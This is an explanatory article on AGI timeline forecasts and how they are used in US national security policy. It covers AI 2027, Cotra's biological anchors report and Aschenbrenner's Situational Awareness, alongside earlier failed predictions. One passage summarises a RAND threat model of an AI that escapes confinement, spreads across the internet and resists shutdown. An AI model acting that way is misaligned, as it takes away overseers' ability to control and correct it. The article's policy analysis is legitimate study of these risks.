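# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence for 2026–2027 and their use in national security policy

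## What an AGI forecast says and why governments want one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better at it than the best humans. Since 2024, several widely read forecasts have predicted AGI, or the automation of the research that might produce it, around 2026 to 2028. People inside and outside the US government have used those dates to argue for different policies, including a government crash programme to build AGI first, export controls on advanced chips, new oversight bodies and a deliberate slowdown.

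A year alone is a poor guide to what a forecaster believes. A full timeline forecast includes a milestone defined well enough that people could later agree whether it had happened, a probability distribution over dates, and a condition such as "if nothing slows development".

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland's estimate had a midpoint of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. Nikola Jurkovic used the same definition and general method, and his estimate had a midpoint of 2028 and an interval from 2026 to 2040. Both forecasters assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments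 or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains.

### Mode and median

Most of the confusion about AGI dates comes from mixing up the mode and the median of a forecast. The mode is the single most likely arrival date, while the median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The invented numbers below show how far apart the two can be.

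| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% |
| 2029 | 10% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| 2031 | 6% | 60% |
| 2032 | 5% | 65% |
| 2033 | 4% | 69% |
| 2034 | 3% | 72% |
| 2035 | 3% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | – |

The mode is 2027, the year with the highest figure in the middle column. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total in the right-hand column passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is skewed, since AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but cannot arrive before today. A journalist might write that this forecaster "predicts AGI in 2027", although the forecaster gives that year only about one chance in six. For an official concerned with the presidential term that ends in January 2029, the relevant figure is the 36%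 in the right-hand column, rather than the mode or the median.

This mix-up happened with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, had said much the same at the launch, in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while the team was writing and that other members' medians were later. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

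Readers remembered the title better than the caveat. When Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model with later dates, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, compared the old mode with the new model's median-based date. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected to the comparison but conceded that the group had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The group's medians had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied.

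### What the condition does

Suppose the table above holds only if nothing slows development, and the same forecaster sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push AGI past 2035. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 then falls to 0.7 × 54%, or about 38%, and the median moves from 2030 to 2034, even though the forecaster's opinion of the technology has not changed.

Forecasters have not always made clear whether their dates allow for non-technical slowdowns. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the group's earlier supplementary materials implied such an allowance, although some of its forecasters were assuming the opposite. The group now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That forecast is arguably more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because it describes what happens if nobody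 does, but it is the wrong one for predicting when AGI will actually arrive.

A forecast may also assume that an earlier milestone is reached by a particular date. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the length of "takeoff", the period in which AI moves from automating AI research to superintelligence. Its median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. These dates assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027, about three years before Lifland's own median for that milestone. Quoting "superintelligence by April 2028" without that assumption therefore misstates Lifland's forecast.

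### The order of the milestones

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development usually expect a sequence. The definitions in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) are among the more exact:

1. An Automated Coder (AC) can do all of an AI company's coding. The group's later test is whether the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding.
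2. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also choose the experiments and interpret them, which makes the human researchers unnecessary.
3. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in practically every kind of cognitive work. This is the group's version of AGI.
4. A superintelligence is as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

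Coding comes first because training data for it are plentiful and a computer can often check the result, whereas nobody can quickly judge a choice of research direction. Each step should then speed up the next, but less than proportionally, because a company that has automated its coding still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the steps would merge, with the first superhuman coder already able, or very nearly able, to do the whole research job.

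A forecast for the first rung is therefore not a forecast of AGI, though people often cite it as one. Two forecasts of "AGI" may also concern different events. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a group that measures AI capabilities, collects the competing definitions. The oldest, from a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, covers systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels in 2023 and put ChatGPT on the lowest, "Emerging AGI", so by that standard a kind of AGI has existed for years. Other definitions use only economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth of the world economy.

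A system can pass one of these tests long before it passes another. A company might earn $100 billion from a system that fails at much of what experts do, and a system that matched every expert might take years to affect growth statistics. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

Since September 2026, the executive branch has officially called artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", under President Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. It applies, for example, to the AI behind a federal website that answers questions about government services. A government document's use of the term therefore doesn't indicate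 whether anyone has reached superintelligence in the forecasters' sense.

### Where the dates come from

Forecasters use three kinds of method. They can fit a curve to a measure of AI performance and extrapolate it to find when it reaches the level they associate with the milestone. They can estimate how much of each input to AI progress (computing power, algorithmic improvement and research labour) the milestone needs and when developers will have it. Or they can combine the judgments of AI researchers, professional forecasters or traders on prediction markets.

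A few measures recur in the first family. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, an AI with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number.

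Models of inputs rely mostly on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. Forecasters count it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A developer who trains with ten times the computing power and an algorithm ten times as efficient raises effective compute a hundredfold, or by two OOMs.

In practice, forecasters combine these families of methods. The AI Futures Project starts from a performance trend, links it to effective compute, simulates how AI speeds up research, and then lets each forecaster adjust the output by judgement. The group acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

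### Why the date matters to security officials

Warships, chip factories and treaties take years to complete, so officials who start one want some idea of what the world will be like when it is finished. In a February 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises US policymakers, described five "hard national security problems" that AGI might create. The next month Mitre (2025) presented the argument to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked the senators what the government would do if, in the next few years, a leading lab announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. Such a model would be near the bottom of the ladder, closer to an Automated Coder than to AGI, so the coding forecasts are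 the relevant ones for an official who fears its arrival.

Mitre and Predd's first problem is the "wonder weapon", a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defences that its owner could strike first and leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind. A lead of a few months might matter in this case, if the advantage is real and lasts. Participants in a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage was real and would last. Their views on that question shaped how seriously they considered options that would help American AI development but somewhat reduce stability in a crisis.

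The second problem, systemic shifts in power, would develop more slowly. For instance, AGI might make military forces easier or harder to hide. If AI could pick submarines out of noisy sensor data, countries that rely on concealment would lose an advantage no matter who had built the AI. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology well tends to matter more than inventing it. If so, the date to watch would be when military use becomes widespread, which a forecast of the first AGI does not include.

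The third problem is that an AI could act as a "malicious mentor" to nonexperts, taking them through the steps of making, say, virulent malware. Mitre grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but adds that AI agents may also do some of the work. METR observes that systems short of AGI could pose such risks to a lesser degree.

The fourth is that an AI might become an actor in its own right. Mitre imagines one with advanced programming skills that breaks out of its confinement, operates across the internet and resists being turned off because that would keep it from achieving its objective.

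The last problem is instability, which comes from the race itself. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may act before the rival gets there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility of sabotage or attacks on datacentres. Mitre points out that beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and about the advantage it would bring, could matter as much as the technology. A government convinced by a forecast that its rival will have AGI in 2027 has the same motive to strike even if the forecast is wrong.

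Measures against one of these problems can worsen another. Mitre said in an interview with RAND that a Manhattan Project for AGI might secure an American lead but spur China to race, and that a moratorium might keep a rogue AI from escaping but let another country get ahead.

### Preparing without a date

Mitre and Predd did not forecast when AGI would arrive, or whether it would. In the same interview, Mitre said he did not know the most plausible course of AI over the next five years. His case for preparing depends only on AGI being plausible and its consequences being very large. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd add that assuming the opposite would risk leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) cites the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine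 as precedents, arguing that policymakers could see many of the underlying forces beforehand but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes.

Suppose contingency planning costs $100 million and would avert $1 trillion of damage if AGI arrived. The planning is worth its cost if the chance of AGI in the period it covers is above one in ten thousand, so it is justified whether that chance is 10% or 50%. Mitre proposed inexpensive steps of this kind in spoken testimony: officials should understand the current technology, military operators should experiment with it, and the government should have plans ready for a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a January meeting where attendees, including two members of Congress and experts from RAND, looked for similar "no-regrets" actions.

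A policy that costs $500 billion, in money or lost growth, and would avert the same damage is worthwhile only if the probability of that damage is above 50%, so the decision depends on the forecast. Crash programmes and long moratoriums are closer to this case than to the inexpensive one. Even the inexpensive case depends partly on dates, because the probability has to apply to a period that officials plan for. Chorev and Predd write of events that could force themselves on decision-makers "this decade, if not during this presidential term", which is also a timeline forecast, though a loose one.

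## Earlier predictions, from the 1960s to the biological anchors report of 2020

Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that took forty, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists both among forecasts that came true late or not at all. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". Three years later *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The website Boys Who Cried AI treats the end of that range, 1978, as his deadline. Minsky later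 said the magazine had misquoted him.

Most of their colleagues were more cautious. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the field, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares their answers with six well-known early statements. Michie's respondents expected a longer wait than the people who made those statements, and they were not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. The comparison is rough, because Michie seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, but the well-known statements are still unrepresentative of what the field believed.

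### A database of failed and pending dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to study such forecasts systematically. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or, where the predictor gave one, the date by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving. He did not adjust the dates of predictions that mentioned only partial AI or superintelligence. He also separated experts in AI and software from journalists, writers and amateurs.

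The experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). The distributions of these intervals looked almost identical for the two groups, and much the same for the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

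They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and the predicted date fell within five years of it in only 12, so the theory failed.

The finding about experts is persuasive, mostly because they disagree with one another. The evidence that forecasters tend to place AI about twenty years away is weaker. Two-thirds of the expert predictions fall outside the 16-to-25-year band, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves call the clustering weak evidence. The evidence that predictions resemble failed ones is weaker still. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed group excludes almost all predictions of a distant year. AI Impacts also points out that comparing failed forecasts with all forecasts is different from comparing old forecasts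 with new ones.

Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for why experts would be bad at predicting when AI will arrive. People get better at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts that AI will arrive in twenty years gets no such feedback. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take if it needs only money and hard work, which Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", but nobody can do this for a problem that needs a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A forecaster who derives AI's arrival from the growth of computing power is assuming that AI needs only grind, and has to show that no new insight is needed.

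Forecasts made since 2024 put AGI or automated AI research only a few years ahead, so the habit of saying "twenty years" doesn't explain them. Minsky's 1970 forecast is the closer precedent. Many people conclude from cases like his that everyone should discount what AI researchers say now, because researchers have over-hyped the field before. Muehlhauser (2016) examined that argument for Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, because it could have changed the foundation's own expectations.

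### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason over large stores of knowledge, translate between languages and hold a conversation. Japanese companies had recently taken much of the memory-chip market from American ones, so the plan alarmed people in Washington. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), co-wrote a 1983 book urging the United States to respond.

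In October 1983, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out its answer to Japan in *Strategic Computing*. According to War on the Rocks, DARPA also saw computing power as the main limit on AI and believed that machines thousands of times faster would soon matter to the armed forces as much as traditional weapons did. Its overall aim was to give the country a broad range of machine intelligence technology and demonstrate it on military problems. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reprints a passage in which the agency told Congress that the military might launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" instead of remotely piloted ones.

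Each service got an application: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" to help in the cockpit for the Air Force, and software for managing battles for the Navy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. DARPA's planners chose these partly for what they thought the technology would allow and partly for what would intrigue the services, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. They then set many of the technical targets to suit the applications. Computers were supposed to understand speech in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit. The land vehicle had a target for almost every year, from following a road in 1985 to handling a mixture of roads and open country in 1990. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million in the first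 five years and had spent over $1 billion by 1993.

The vehicle followed a road in 1985, at less than walking pace, and went faster in later trials. But it had trouble with shadows and changes in the light, and DARPA dropped the project before the 1990 target. The Navy's Pacific Fleet received a working expert system that helped planners reassign ships. The pilot's associate ran in simulators and never entered service. In speech recognition, a 1988 system from Carnegie Mellon University could recognise continuous speech from unfamiliar speakers with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, which was a real advance but only a tenth of the office target. The programme did better with hardware, where it supported parallel computers such as the Connection Machine. It did not produce machine intelligence in the broad sense of the plan, and from 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office cut the AI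 work heavily.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland 2002), a history of the programme, describes a "failure to connect" in its AI work and a "tyranny of the demonstration" in its work on the land vehicle. A project with a public test every year has to prepare for the test, even when the time would be better spent on research into the underlying problem. Target dates therefore affected the work as well as the budget.

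Japan's project ended in 1992. Its engineers had built parallel machines for logical reasoning, but few customers wanted them, and the project never produced computers that could converse and translate. DARPA had spent a billion dollars partly in response to a rival's forecast that proved wrong, though some of the money produced useful technology. The episode is a mild example of the instability Mitre described to the Senate.

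### Biological anchors

Armstrong and Sotala had advised forecasters to break the problem into parts and build explicit models. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this on a much larger scale in a report of more than 200 pages, released in September 2020 with the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. Her milestone was "transformative AI", meaning AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined that impact as a tenfold increase in the growth rate of the world economy, which would then double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Many later writers treat her date as a date for AGI, which is a different event.

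Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough computing power to train a transformative model. She first estimated how much it would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered several ways of measuring the computation that produced it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises her estimates, in basic arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the weight she gave each one.

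| Anchor | What it assumes | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a brain performs from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with brain-like processing power has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
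| Neural network, medium horizon | The tasks last from about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The tasks last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | – | 10% |

The evolution anchor is the easiest to reproduce. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the processing power of a nematode worm. Neurons have existed for very roughly 600 million years, or 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds. If each animal performs about 5,000 operations a second, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

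The neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and they differ mostly in "effective horizon length", the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Feedback on predicting the next word comes almost at once, while feedback on running a research project might take months. Training requires many such trials, so each step from a short to a medium to a long horizon multiplies the computation by around 300. Cotra regarded horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

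In the second step she projected what developers could afford. She expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025, after which the budget of the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, levelling off after falling by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

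The last step was to calculate what share of the distribution of requirements could be met in each year. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with the probability passing 50% in 2052. Cotra stated her median as 2050, rounding to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### The 2022 revision

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. The most important reason for the change was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could do the rest. If human researchers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI researchers made them ten times faster, the work would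 take one year. AI research also seemed unusually suited to short-horizon training, which supported the anchors that required less training compute.

She had also found that her figure for how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was almost ten times too low. At the rate of progress she had assumed, a tenfold improvement would take less than three years.

Cotra acknowledged that social pressures could bias her revised forecast. She might change it too little because a large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse, or too much because most of her friends expected AI soon. A reader commenting on her post asked whether she still thought algorithms took two and a half years to double in efficiency, since newer data suggested one year.

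### One parameter and two decades

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, reassessed the report using measurements that Epoch AI had made since. He judged Cotra close to right on the growth of spending and the price of computation, so she had more or less foreseen the datacentre boom. The weak point was the one the reader had found, her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%.

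Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition, which found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 system, took 44 times less computation by 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or about 70% improvement a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers had been optimising directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark, and progress towards something as broad as transformative AI would probably be slower. Later work suggested that she should have adjusted the rate upwards instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component.

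GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and Alexander puts the distance to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. In a simplified version of the model, if effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years. Cotra's rates were about 1.4 for spending, 1.3 for price and 1.3 for algorithms, which multiply to a *g* of about 2.4.

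| Case | Growth in physical compute per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 1.8× | 1.3× | 2.4× | 32 | 2052 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 1.8× | 3.0× | 5.5× | 16 | 2036 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

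Changing only the assumption about algorithms brings the date forward by 16 years. If Cotra had used the image-recognition rate without reducing it, the same calculation would have given about 2045.

The third row weakens the claim that Cotra was right about everything else. Her combined growth rate for spending and price was half the measured growth rate of physical compute, and correcting only that moves the date almost as far. Part of the difference comes from longer training runs, which she did not model. The calculation is also unfair to her because it applies her slower post-2025 spending growth from 2020 onwards, which leaves out the early boom she expected. Alexander acknowledges several smaller errors, all in the same direction. He also writes that Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth a year, but that figure is Epoch AI's measurement of growth in physical compute, not the product of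 her assumptions.

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach by modelling how AI would speed up AI research, and his central run reached full automation of the economy around 2040. John Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, which moved the date to late 2034. He got to around 2030 only by also estimating that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Alexander credits the 2030 result to the new growth rates alone, but more than a third of the shift from 2040 came from the automation estimate, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data.

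The value of the algorithms parameter is still disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates that work out to improvements of roughly three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023 to 2025. This measures catch-up, or how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and it includes improvements made after the main training run. The best models don't necessarily improve at the same rate.

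Criticism of the anchors themselves turned out to matter less than the critics expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had objected that a new paradigm would make the whole calculation irrelevant. No such paradigm had appeared by early 2026, though his conclusion that 2050 was too late has held up better than his reason for it. The most useful criticism came from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who pointed out that Cotra had used single values for the price and algorithm trends where she should have used ranges. Using ranges would have produced a much larger chance of early dates.

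### Too early and too late

Simon's date was too early by more than forty years. Cotra's median date is 2050, so it can't yet be shown wrong in the same way. The growth she forecast, with the economy doubling every two and a half years, has not arrived either. But the rate of progress she assumed was too slow, and with the measured rate her method gives a date in the early 2030s.

The two errors call for opposite corrections. An official in 2020 who remembered Minsky and Strategic Computing might have read "2050", allowed for the field's history of hype and planned for 2070, making the forecast worse. Alexander similarly criticizes people who take a forecast's uncertainty as a reason to carry on as normal, when it also means that AI could arrive sooner. Cotra's report did give an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, which would have been enough to justify the inexpensive steps Mitre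 later recommended.

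## Situational Awareness and the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that predicts AGI by 2027 and a US government project to build superintelligence at about the same time. By September he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), so he had a financial as well as a reputational stake in the forecast.

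Aschenbrenner defines AGI as an AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expects the same systems could do almost any job that a person can do remotely, though robotics might take longer. His milestone is therefore much more demanding than an Automated Coder.

### Counting the orders of magnitude

In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner extends the trends that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The computing power used to train the best models had grown by about half an OOM, or roughly threefold, a year. Better algorithms had added about the same again, so the two together raise effective compute by one OOM, or tenfold, a year. These rates have held up well. They are close to the measured rates that move Cotra's date from 2052 to 2032, and RAND also puts the gain from algorithms at roughly threefold a year.

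Over four years, the trends give two orders of magnitude (OOMs) from computing power and two from algorithms. Aschenbrenner also considers a larger training cluster, costing over $100 billion, which would supply three OOMs of computing power, and he gives a range of one to three for algorithms. The low figures add up to three OOMs and the high figures to six, which gives his overall range.

| Case | Computing power (OOMs) | Algorithms (OOMs) | Total (OOMs) | Growth in effective compute |
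|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1,000× |
| Both trends for four years | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10,000× |
| Larger cluster | 3 | 2 | 5 | 100,000× |
| High end | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1,000,000× |

His best guess is about five, although his own trends add up to four. He could reach five by assuming the larger cluster, which he calls plausible, rather than the smaller one, which he calls very likely. He could also reach it by counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, which is nearly five years. He doesn't say which he had in mind.

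The missing order of magnitude (OOM) matters because Aschenbrenner predicts a jump as large as the one from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to GPT-4. He estimates that jump took 4.5 to 6 OOMs, so five would repeat it but four would not. About two of those OOMs came in a single year, when OpenAI went from a small experiment to filling a whole datacentre, a step he calls unusual. To illustrate his best guess, he supposes that GPT-4 took three months to train and that a leading company could train an equally capable model in a minute in 2027. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so that speedup would take about five OOMs. With four, training would take about 13 minutes.

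His third source of progress is what he calls "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. Examples include letting a model reason step by step and giving it tools such as a web browser. Such changes improved GPT-4's results on METR's tasks for AI agents. The basic model completed 5% of the tasks, the version that OpenAI released completed 20%, and later training and tools brought the figure to nearly 40%.

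Aschenbrenner expected a large gain from letting models think for longer. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens (roughly, words) a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently correspond to a few minutes of thought. Millions of tokens, four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more, would correspond to months. A 2021 study of the board game Hex found that 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace one OOM of training. At that rate, four OOMs of thinking would be worth about three of training. Aschenbrenner left this gain out of his total. Three months after the essay appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model built to think for longer before answering, so he was right about the direction, but whether the Hex ratio applies to language models is a separate question.

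### Where the calculation stops

This arithmetic doesn't show how much effective compute is needed to do an AI researcher's job, and the sum would be the same if automating AI research required eight OOMs beyond GPT-4. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a clever high school student, and infers that another jump of the same size should produce something like a PhD or an expert. He admits that such comparisons are "difficult and flawed". A school year does not correspond to a fixed amount of effective compute, and passing school exams is different from doing a job for months.

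In the simplified version of Cotra's model, AGI lies about twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs) beyond GPT-3. At one OOM a year, developers would have covered about eight by the end of 2027, with four remaining. Aschenbrenner's forecast uses nearly the same growth rate but reaches AGI about five years earlier because it assumes a lower threshold. Cotra tried to calculate her threshold from the human brain, while Aschenbrenner made a judgement based on what recent models could do, which is a reasonable approach.

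Among early critics, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay's assumptions needed much more scrutiny. The policy writer Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text. Ball expected further improvements in this ability to make models more reliable at difficult tasks, but doubted that they alone would produce flashes of genius.

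Aschenbrenner gives no probability for AGI by 2027. He calls it "strikingly plausible" and later says that "we are on course" for it. In an addendum, he writes that the most likely year should fall later this decade and that people can reasonably disagree about the median. He also sees "a very real chance" that progress stalls because developers run out of text to train on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large crawl of the public internet contains about 30 trillion without duplicates.

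The addendum also explains why he concentrates so much of the probability in the 2020s. Companies can raise spending on a model from a million dollars to a hundred billion only once, and after that it can grow little faster than the economy. Chip designers will run out of easy ways to specialise their chips for AI. He expects more than ten OOMs this decade and a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. If AGI needs more than that, it could be a long way off. This reasoning implies a forecast with a high peak in the next few years and a long tail, so if AGI has not arrived by about 2032, the expected date should move back by much more than the years that have passed.

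### From a date to a government project

In the rest of the essay, Aschenbrenner argues that AGI would soon become a military matter. He estimates in *From AGI to Superintelligence* that companies in 2027 will have enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million automated researchers. If these researchers made algorithmic progress ten times as fast as people do, they would gain five orders of magnitude in a year.

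The factor of ten is also a judgement. Aschenbrenner considers it conservative, since research labour would grow about a millionfold, but he accepts that the researchers would have to share limited computing power for their experiments. He credits a friend, James Bradbury, with perhaps the most compelling objection, which is that if extra researchers sped things up so much, the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning should contribute more to the leading companies' progress than they do. In Aschenbrenner's slower version, AIs that can nearly do a researcher's job appear in 2026 or 2027, the tenfold acceleration comes in 2028, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade.

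Aschenbrenner's military argument, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts from the 1991 Gulf War, in which he puts the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He argues that if superintelligence packed a century of military research into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give a similar advantage. He thinks such a lead might even allow a country to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them, while a country with new designs would still need factories. Aschenbrenner assumes that robots would soon meet that need. Mitre reads military history as showing that adopting a technology well tends to matter more than inventing it, which suggests a slower change.

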